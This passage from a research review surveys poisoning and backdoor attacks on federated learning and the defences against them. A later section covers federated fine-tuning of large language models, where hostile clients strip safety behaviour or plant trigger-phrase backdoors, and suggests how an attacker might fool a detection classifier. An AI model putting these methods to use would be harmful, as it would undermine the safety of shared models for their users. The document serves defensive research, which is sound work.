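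Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the slow attack on clipping described earlier, over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending crafted updates. Accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. So the more elaborate rules can add some protection in a long training run. But with 10% of the FEMNIST clients hostile, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping did.

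The second defence is a cap on how many examples each client may train on. In the strongest data-poisoning tests, a hostile FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples, about 1,000 times as many as the average client had. The researchers argue that 100 times the average is a realistic maximum, since phones can process only so much data in a round. With that limit and a realistic share of hostile clients, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust aggregation rules. With plain averaging, the effect depended on the dataset.

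The server never receives the clients' training examples, so it can't count them, and the client's own software has to enforce the cap. This stops attackers who only poison their training data, but not those who write their own updates.

### What the elaborate rules cost

A defence also has to leave the model useful when nobody attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attackers and 1,000 clients whose data differed.

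| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6 |
| Norm clipping | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| DnC | 86.1 |
| Geometric median | 84.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| CRFL | 64.1 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

Krum loses almost 40 points because it keeps one client's update and discards the rest. The average client had only 50 images, with some classes much more common than others, so each round taught the model little about the classes that client had few images of. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, recovers nearly all of the loss.

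However, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider Multi-Krum too slow for production systems, where a round can have up to 5,000 clients. Clipping needs only the length of each update.

### Limits of the argument for small shares

These findings apply only to untargeted attacks. The paper notes that simple label flipping, which barely affects overall accuracy, can still plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

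The estimate of the attacker's costs also assumes that every hostile client is a real phone. If an attacker could write a program that passes for thousands of phones, they would not need to buy or break into any. They could also use the program to send any update they chose, so the lower limit of 0.01% for crafted updates would no longer make sense. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. They reply that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is good advice, but the model's safety would then depend on checks that the study did not test.

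A model with fewer users is also cheaper to attack. If a company trained a separate keyboard model for a language with a million users, 1% of that model's clients would be 10,000 phones, or $250,000 at $25 each. Those phones wouldn't be a noticeable share of the company's whole network.

Zhang and colleagues object that the study used few hostile clients and so left the effect of larger groups unclear. This is only partly fair, because up to 10% of clients were hostile in some of its tests. But those tests don't represent a small group of institutions, where one compromised hospital out of ten is already 10% and three are 30%.

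Shejwalkar and colleagues tested federated learning between institutions only against data poisoning by the institutions' customers or patients. With 50 institutions, the poisoning had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the hostile users were spread out or concentrated in a few institutions. They didn't test crafted updates, which they consider unlikely in such systems. A consortium that is less confident of this would do better to plan for the large shares of hostile participants used in the older simulations.

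### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is most relevant to such consortia because every client takes part in every round. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations, with client data that are either similar or different and two methods of local training. The table gives average accuracy in percent under attacks that craft updates, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, accuracy averaged across all defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

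| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Krum with bucketing | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

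On MNIST, the trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all did worse than no defence, while clipping did much better than any of them. On CIFAR-10, clipping ranked in the middle of the group but still beat plain averaging by eight points.

Bucketing did worst on both datasets, although it had helped considerably in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. It may have done poorly here because it can withstand fewer attackers than the rule it is combined with.

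FLTrust performed best, but the test favoured it. Its trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, so there was little risk of it treating an unrepresented group as hostile. When clients' data differed, FLTrust averaged about 80%, followed by DnC and norm clipping at about 66%.

In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, sending random noise unexpectedly did about as much damage as the Fang attack. Noise reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, the Fang attack reduced it to 50.5%, and ALIE only reduced it to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that ALIE's formula gave too small a shift and needed adjusting by hand. Averaging over all the defences also favours crude attacks, because some defences, including the plain average, do little to stop them. Subtler attacks are a bigger concern than crude ones for a server that already uses a good robust rule.

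Label flipping did little damage, leaving average accuracy at 91.5% on MNIST and 70.1% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the earlier finding that data poisoning is weak, although the benchmark used a version that targeted a particular label and wasn't designed to lower overall accuracy.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

Some newer attacks are designed to defeat defences that examine one round at a time. PoisonedFL, from 2025, keeps the attackers' updates consistent from round to round so that their effects add up. In Shome and Eiers' tests on CIFAR-10, again with 9 of 25 clients hostile, it reduced accuracy to 10% under plain averaging and the trimmed mean, and to 13.9% under the median. Krum, which had failed badly against Min-Sum, reached 57.4%, the best result of any rule against PoisonedFL. An operator who tested only one of these attacks could easily choose the wrong rule.

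Shome and Eiers propose a defence called CRAFT, in which the server compresses and decompresses every update and records five statistics about how it changes, such as the size of the error and how many values have become nearly zero. The server then finds the smallest region around one client's statistics that contains more than half of the clients, and gives less weight to clients further from the centre. A client halfway to the edge gets half the full weight, and one at the edge gets about 6%. Finally, the server takes a weighted median of the updates.

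Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, CRAFT's accuracy ranged from 54% to 59%, compared with 51% to 60% for DnC. On three datasets, CRAFT had the best result in 7 of 18 cases and was within 1.7 points of the best in the others. Its main advantage over DnC is that the server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. Shome and Eiers designed CRAFT for clients with similar data and did not compare it with norm clipping.

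They also tested an attacker who knows about CRAFT but could only adjust the strength of inner product manipulation. Adjusting it made little difference on CIFAR-10 but did more damage on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. An attacker who also chose the update's direction to make its statistics look normal might do more damage.

Attackers can also behave honestly for a while to gain trust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against clients that decide in each round whether to poison, so the share of hostile clients keeps changing. The server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It reduces each update to a point in two dimensions and groups points that are close together, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide how close they must be. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of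 the honest group, so that unusual honest clients nearby can join it.

EnCAgg reportedly outperformed existing defences at both low and high shares of hostile participants. A consortium might be able to vouch for two of its hospitals, but a phone company would find it much harder to vouch for any particular phone. The threat model also assumes that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, although Fang and colleagues had already designed attacks in 2020 for attackers who do.

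## Simulated backdoor attacks: hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works

Monitoring overall accuracy won't reveal a good backdoor. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, so a model that misclassified them all as birds would lose at most 0.06 percentage points of accuracy on the dataset's 50,000 training images. The operator could test green cars separately, but would first have to guess that the attacker had chosen them rather than, say, cars with racing stripes.

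### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who only trains on mislabelled green cars achieves little, because averaging shrinks the resulting update, to a hundredth of its size in a round of 100 clients. The model replacement attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced in 2018 compensates by scaling up the update before sending it.

The attacker first trains a copy of the shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, which gives weights *w*\* that handle both. To move the shared model all the way to *w*\*, the attacker needs the average update to equal *w*\* − *w*<sub>old</sub>. By the same calculation as in the earlier ten-client example, in a round of *m* equally weighted clients with honest updates *u<sub>i</sub>*, the attacker sends

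$$u_{\text{attacker}} = m\,(w^* - w_{\text{old}}) - \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i \;\approx\; m\,(w^* - w_{\text{old}}).$$

The attacker can't see the honest updates, but late in training they mostly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore their sum and multiply its own update by about the number of clients in the round. If the honest updates don't quite cancel, the new model is *w*\* plus the small step that the honest clients would have caused anyway.

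Some servers apply only part of the average in each round, so the attacker needs a larger factor. In the image experiment, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round and the server applied a tenth of their average, so the factor was 100 instead of 10. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it gradually and check whether the backdoor works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors smaller than the formula requires still gave high accuracy on the backdoor.

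"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested three image backdoors, which made the model label green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Only the attacker had training images with these features. Over 100 rounds, an attacker who manipulated the model updates of 1% of the clients did as well as one who only poisoned the training data of 20%.

In the word-prediction experiment, about 83,000 Reddit users served as clients, with 100 selected per round. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Controlling 0.01% of the clients, about eight people, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The attacker's clients would be selected only about once in those 100 rounds, so this result depends heavily on how long the backdoor lasts after a single successful replacement. The model's accuracy on ordinary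 text was at most 20%, so a backdoor that worked half the time was still more reliable than most of its predictions. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once, each at least 90% accurate, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%.

The earlier comparison with 400 data poisoners comes from the paper's introduction. The results section puts the number needed for data poisoning at 2.5% of the clients, or about 2,000. Model replacement needed far fewer clients than either figure.

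Krum, which selects the submitted model closest to its neighbours, made the attack easier. Honest updates were noisy and scattered, so an attacker could get a backdoored model selected by keeping it close to the current shared model, without scaling up the update. Combining updates by their median made it harder to replace the shared model with a backdoored one, but lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

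### Clipping and light noise

Model replacement needs a very long update, so norm clipping is an obvious response. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted images.

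With one attacker in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients, limiting each update to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely changed them. An attacker who knows the limit can still send an update of length 3, but among 30 clients this moves the shared model by only 0.1. A limit of 5 failed on its own but worked better once the server added a little random noise, much less than a meaningful privacy guarantee would require.

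Sun and colleagues found that, even without a defence, the backdoor was less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were hostile. It was also harder to plant when the attacker targeted more writers, because the model had more exceptions to learn and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* repeated the digit experiment in 2020 and extended it to text. On digits, clipping at 5 with light noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had 60% to 70% accuracy after clipping at 10. On tweets, backdoor accuracy was 43% after clipping at 15, and adding noise reduced it to 35%. So a clipping limit that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another.

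Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping with noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. Some of their word backdoors still worked when at least 5% of the clients in the round were hostile. They considered 5% realistic, while Shejwalkar and colleagues later put the realistic share of clients sending crafted updates at 0.01%. Much of the disagreement about clipping is over how many attackers to expect, and the experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

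### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

Honest clients can undo a backdoor only if some of them have examples that contradict it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) answered Sun and colleagues by choosing inputs that almost no other client had. These included photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative.

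A rare trigger also requires a smaller change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this by changing words in the sentence about pasta and recording the length of the update needed to plant the backdoor.

| Last word of the trigger | Predicted word | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

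"Tastes" is much rarer than "is" in Reddit comments, and "amazing" is much more common than "delicious". A backdoor that pairs a rare trigger with a common ending is therefore the easiest to keep within a clipping limit.

Wang and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that could only change its training data and a stronger one that could also alter the training program. The stronger attacker kept its model within a set distance of the shared one so that clipping would have little effect. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, ten clients took part in each round and one of them was an attacker every tenth round, so 1% of all updates were hostile. The weaker attack got past clipping and the geometric median but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. The stronger attack got past every defence they tried, and Krum helped it by discarding honest updates.

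The backdoor weakened when honest clients also held some of the rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. This narrows the conflict with Sun and colleagues' findings. Clipping works best when honest training also weakens the backdoor, which happens much less when the backdoor uses rare inputs.

Defences that stopped the weaker attack also hurt honest clients with unusual data. In one test with about 90 clients, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, so the model was poor at recognising WOW planes. With no defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor.

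Wang and colleagues also argued that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. Their theorem starts from adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly so that a model misreads them. Suppose alterations of size at most *ε* would make the model give the attacker's answer on each of *N* chosen inputs. Then new weights *W′* for a single layer exist that produce the same answers on the unaltered inputs, with

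$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\rho}.$$

Here *ρ* measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. With the new weights, the model treats each chosen input as if it had the alteration, and its answers on all the other examples stay the same. If small alterations to inputs can fool a model, a small change to its weights can therefore also backdoor it.

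The proof requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples. That is a demanding condition for a large dataset. Their experiments did find that wider networks were easier to backdoor. They also proved that checking whether a network matches the correct function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases. But the check may still be manageable for the backdoors that attackers actually plant, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case.

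### Splitting the trigger among several clients

The distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, appeared in 2020. Its trigger is a pattern of pixels divided into pieces, and each hostile client trains on images with only one piece. The full pattern then activates the backdoor in the finished model. The attack's designers reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack in which a single attacker used the whole trigger.

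In that comparison, DBA both split the trigger and used four attackers instead of one. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the two changes by comparing one attacker, four attackers who each used the whole trigger, and four who each used a piece of it. They did 875 training runs on images, most with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round.

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned. In a repeat of DBA's own setting, the success rate remaining after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher with a split trigger than with one attacker who had acted once. But it was 22.8 points higher with four attackers who each used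 the whole trigger, and one attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. DBA's advantage came mainly from having four chances to poison the model.

Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. DBA put them close together in one corner, but when each corner of the image had one piece, the split trigger worked better than the whole one on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of traffic signs. A single piece could also activate the backdoor. In models trained on pieces, the best piece alone typically worked 86% as well as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. A test that uses only the full trigger would miss this. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025 that used DBA, most of them proposing defences, and none had tested the pieces separately.

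### Why backdoors fade

Suppose a backdoor depends on raising one weight from 0.2 to 0.5. If honest clients' ordinary predictions also depend on that weight, their next updates will probably pull it back towards 0.2. If those predictions hardly depend on it, the weight may stay at 0.5 for hundreds of rounds.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' one-off attacks, backdoor accuracy reached nearly 100% at once and then declined, although even a weak word-prediction backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted very early faded quickly because the model was still learning common words and honest updates were large. Those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last much longer. Backdoors with rare trigger sentences also lasted, because each client updates the stored representations only of words in its own text.

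*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that avoids the weights honest clients change most. It relies on a small share of the weights accounting for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker finds the weights that changed most in the shared model during the last round (the top 1% or so works well) and trains the backdoor using only the others.

They tested it mainly on Reddit text with 8,000 clients, using the tightest clipping limit that didn't slow honest training. The table shows how many rounds it took for backdoor accuracy to fall below 50% after the attackers left. The attackers had taken part in 80 rounds in the first three rows, 150 in the fourth and 40 in the last two.

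| Setting | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |
| Shorter attack, no noise | 17 | 70 |
| Shorter attack, light noise | 13 | 41 |

The advantage was greatest for the one-word trigger, a common word whose weights honest clients keep changing. Noise reduced how long Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted by about 41%, compared with about 24% for the ordinary backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise affects Neurotoxin more because it also disturbs the weights that honest clients leave alone. A more direct countermeasure, applying only the largest changes in each round, weakened the attack on Reddit text but did not eliminate it.

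When Lian and colleagues tried a version of Neurotoxin on images, it did no better than an ordinary lone attacker. They caution that their version may have been worse than the tuned original, so the result is only weak evidence against the method.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker simulates several future rounds, using its own clean data as a stand-in for everyone else's. It then adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation. This lets the attacker find changes to the model that honest clients are unlikely to reverse, even if no fixed group of weights is safe from being overwritten.

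In one test, the attacker sent 100 of about 20,000 updates in all, at random times during the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary backdoor. Wen and colleagues designed the attack to get around clipping and found that it did not break other defences.

### Attacking once or many times

Clipping makes it very difficult to replace the model in a single round, so a careful attacker has to take part in many rounds, which is much easier for a member of a small consortium than for a single phone. According to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, an attacker working alone also has to use more poisoned data than one working in a group, which makes the attack easier to detect.

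The simulations probably overstate what repeated attacks could do on a large phone network. If the server selects 1,000 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients send crafted updates, a hostile client appears about once every ten rounds, as often as in the weaker of Sun and colleagues' attacks. But with clipping, it has about a thousandth of the influence in that round, compared with a thirtieth in their test. Even Neurotoxin's largest test, in which 150 of 300,000 updates were hostile, gave attackers five times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A durable backdoor could still build up if training ran long enough, but none of these experiments shows how long that would take.

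How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when the operator stops training. If the operator releases the model soon after the attack, a backdoor that would have faded in 30 rounds will still be there. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients never measured how well the backdoor worked after the attackers had left.

### Defences that filter updates

In FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, the server groups similar updates and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to reduce the effect of any attackers it missed.

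Lian and colleagues compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10, where four of the 100 clients were hostile. The table gives percentages. The last two columns are for attackers who used the whole trigger.

| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Hostile updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with light noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 86.6 | 100 |
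| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 21.8 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 86.5 | 63.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 84.5 | 5.2 |

Clipping with light noise did far worse here than in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The attackers did not need to enlarge their updates, because there were four of them and only ten clients per round. The split trigger was easier to stop under every defence, although DBA has a reputation for stealth.

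Multi-Krum's result offers only limited reassurance, because these attackers did not try to resemble honest clients. Wang and colleagues' stronger attacker did try, and it got past Multi-Krum. Lian and colleagues also describe attacks in which hostile clients coordinate their updates to defeat filters. One from 2022 rotates and rescales the updates to get past FLAME. Another, from 2024, makes each hostile update smaller but keeps their sum the same, so the average changes as much as before while each update looks more ordinary.

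In CoBA, a 2025 attack, the attackers choose a trigger together and keep their models within limits that make detection harder. Its designers tested it against 15 defences and reported that the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time after 100 honest rounds. Lian and colleagues did not run these coordinated attacks, so their table doesn't show how the four defences would handle them.

FLAME, FLTrust and Multi-Krum all require the server to see individual updates, as does FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates have been suspiciously similar over many rounds. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so it rules out all four defences, but clipping can still work with the length proofs described earlier.

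### Repairing the model and asking clients to check it

The server can also repair the finished model, which works with secure aggregation because the server never has to inspect an update. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, in case the backdoor uses them, and then trains the model a little more. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign images of any kind to one class. If it finds one, the server trains the model to ignore it.

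Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images and tried both methods on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning left the backdoors in place, as did further training on clean images alone. Neural Cleanse reduced the backdoors' success rate to between 12% and 58%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. The split trigger with a piece in each corner survived best, with a success rate of 58.4% after the repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same layout. A server with more clean images might do better, but Wang and colleagues point out that collecting clean data that represents all the clients may conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

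Neural Cleanse also works only for patterns added to an image, and only when there are few possible classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor chose from a dictionary of 50,000 words, and its trigger was an ordinary sentence. Their green-car backdoor also used no added pattern.

Clients can help check for backdoors because they have data that the server lacks. In FLIP, clients search for possible triggers and train the model to resist them. In CrowdGuard, clients examine how a model's hidden neurons behave and report their findings, with trusted hardware protecting the process. Hostile clients can also take part in these checks, so the server has to allow for false reports. Honest clients may miss a backdoor if none of their data resembles its trigger, and Wang and colleagues' attackers deliberately chose inputs that resembled few honest clients' data.

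## Experiments on federated fine-tuning of large language models

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, for example to make it follow instructions better. A large language model has billions of weights, too many for most clients to train and upload in every round. In federated fine-tuning, clients therefore usually freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights.

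### How clients tune adapters and a server combines them

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, writes the change to a layer's weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

If *W*<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. The shared dimension, here 8, is called the rank. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with 3.4 million weights for a model with 8 billion.

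*A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so a new adapter leaves the model's output unchanged. Training rounds then work as in ordinary federated learning, except that clients train and send back only *A* and *B*. The server can average the *A*s and the *B*s separately, as in *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It can instead average the products *BA*, which are the changes to the model's weights. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system.

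The two methods give different results, even for a single weight:

| | *B* | *A* | Change to the model, *BA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Client 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the products | | | 5 |
| Average of each matrix, then multiply | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The mismatch can be much worse. If one client has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1 and another has *B* = −1 and *A* = −1, both updates change the weight by 1. Averaging the matrices separately gives 0 × 0 = 0, so two identical weight changes cancel out.

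With bars for averages over the clients, the gap between the two methods is

$$\overline{BA} - \bar B\,\bar A = \overline{(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)}.$$

This is −1 in the table. The gap is small when all clients start from the same adapter and train only briefly, because their matrices stay close to the average. It grows when clients train longer or their data differ more.

Averaging the products is exact, but the result may not fit into one adapter of the original rank. For example, the average of ten rank-8 adapters can have rank 80. Clients could instead share a fixed *A* and train only *B*. Averaging the matrices separately would then give the same result as averaging the products, though the adapter would be less flexible.

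This also affects robust aggregation. If a server takes the median of the *A*s and the median of the *B*s, the theorems bound the error in each matrix but don't directly bound the error in their product. A rule based on distances could also treat the two clients as far apart even though they agreed completely.

### Unsafe answers that look like helpful ones

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile clients could make a shared language model answer dangerous requests. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using ten clients, three of them hostile. Each client held 500 examples, and the server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations. The hostile clients used only data poisoning, training on harmful questions paired with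 harmful answers. These pairs were either taken from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or generated with another language model.

The table shows what percentage of answers to harmful requests an automatic judge classified as safe. The honest clients' conversations came from the LMSYS-Chat collection. The last three rows show the repairs explained below.

| Method | Hostile data from BeaverTails | Hostile data generated by a model |
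|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Plain average | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 9.6 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| Repair with existing data | 44.2 | 34.3 |
| Repair with data from another model | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| Repair with the attacked model's own data | 72.9 | 72.7 |

Ye and colleagues explain that the robust rules did so badly because hostile updates resembled honest ones. An attacker who labels cats as dogs pulls the model in the opposite direction to honest clients. But clients that train on sandwich recipes and clients that train on bomb recipes both teach the model to answer in detail without refusing. When they compared the directions of the clients' updates, the hostile ones did not form a separate group.

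The small number of clients per round probably contributed too. With three of the ten clients hostile and three clients taking part in each round, attackers make up at least two of the three in about 18% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a good result in those rounds. Krum's original guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker among three clients.

The paper's abstract says existing defences gave an improvement of no more than 4 percentage points, but its tables show larger ones. Krum gained 5.4 points in the right-hand column above. On a cruder test that looks for typical refusal phrases, DnC gained 15 points in one of the main comparisons, and nearly 21 when two of the ten clients were hostile. Even with these gains, the model was much less safe than it was without an attack.

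Even one hostile client in ten reduced the score on the test for refusal phrases from 79% to 55% when the honest data came from another collection, WildChat. The attack also worked with 50 and 100 clients when 30% of them were hostile.

The no-attack score of 66% is low because the researchers started from the basic version of Llama 2, before safety training. Without an attack, the honest conversations taught the model to refuse some requests, but the hostile clients largely prevented this. *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026) found that a single hostile participant can also undo safety training that a model has already had. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed a risk to privacy as well in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, where they used one hostile client to make a shared model memorise an honest client's secrets.

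### Repairing the model on the server

After the last round, Ye and colleagues had their server train the combined adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, rather than try to find the attackers. Some examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and others paired ordinary requests with useful answers so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

The best results came from examples written by another language model. The server prompted that model for questions a malicious user might ask, then sent each question back with a warning that it was dangerous and a request for a safe reply. The attacked model could also write its own examples this way, but this helped less with safety and, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, lowered its helpfulness score from 4.1 to 3.7 out of 10.

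Like other repairs to a finished model, this one works with secure aggregation. It also takes little computation compared with 100 rounds of training. The same extra training raised safety on WildChat from 43% to 75% when nobody had attacked, so part of the repaired model's gain comes from safety training that it had not received before. Its score of 84% therefore doesn't mean that the repair removed everything the attackers had taught.

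The attack was also easy to notice, because the model gave unsafe answers to plainly worded harmful requests. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase might survive, since the server's examples would probably not contain the phrase. In the image experiments described earlier, further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors.

### Classifying adapter updates

Tao and colleagues repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, again with ten clients and three selected per round. They varied the share of hostile clients from 20% to 50%. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when 30% of clients were hostile. The honest clients used the same conversations as before, and the hostile clients used BeaverTails.

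| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain average | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 67.1 |
| FLAME | 18.5 | 61.2 |
| Safe-FedLLM, best version | 77.1 | 96.9 |

The ordinary defences were almost useless on Llama 3.1 but recovered a fair part of the lost safety on Qwen 2.5. Whether robust rules can detect this attack therefore depends partly on the model.

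In Safe-FedLLM, the researchers train a classifier on updates labelled honest or hostile before federated learning begins. Its only input is the change in the *B* matrices of the model's first layer, with every change scaled to the same length so that only its direction counts. The classifier estimates the probability that each update is hostile, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. If nearly every client in a round looks suspicious, the server skips the round.

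Ye and colleagues found no separate group of hostile updates, yet this classifier separates them well. The results are compatible because comparing whole updates counts all the weights, most of which may have little to do with safety, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which few directions matter.

The classifier becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, because honest updates change with it. In the version that performed best, each client trains a second "shadow" adapter that never becomes part of the shared model. The server classifies the updates to this adapter, which stay comparable from round to round. In tests on Llama 3.1, this version caught over 99% of hostile updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones, but it doubled the number of weights each client had to train.

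These figures come from favourable conditions. The classifier's training examples came from the same four datasets as the clients' data, though from different parts. All clients had to start from the same random adapter values. Tao and colleagues also say that a classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another.

The experiments didn't include an attacker who tries to fool the classifier, and fooling it seems easy. Each client trains its own shadow adapter, so an attacker who controls the client's software could train the shadow on innocent conversations and the real adapter on harmful ones. The defence is more convincing against someone who can only poison the data, because unaltered software would train both adapters on the same poisoned examples.

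### Looking for clients who agree too much

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, looked for hostile clients by finding updates that were unusually similar, whereas most earlier defences look for updates that are unusually different. Attackers who all train the same backdoor may produce such similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary.

The server links two clients if the cosine similarity between their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network. Finally, it looks for a group of clients with similar numbers that contains more than half of all clients (at least six when there are ten), and excludes the rest.

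In one example, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links. Because the honest clients were the majority and all had the same number of links, the server kept them and removed the attackers.

The experiments used three models of about 7 billion weights each, and ten clients took part in every round. Up to four clients were hostile, and each of these poisoned half of its data. The triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". Depending on the test, the trigger made the model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request, answer a dangerous request or misjudge whether a film review was favourable.

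Against the insult backdoor in Llama 2, FedGraph detected 95.5% of hostile clients on average and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME detected 8% to 31% of them, depending on the trigger, and excluded about half of the honest clients. The backdoor's success rate was 44% to 92% with plain averaging and zero with FedGraph.

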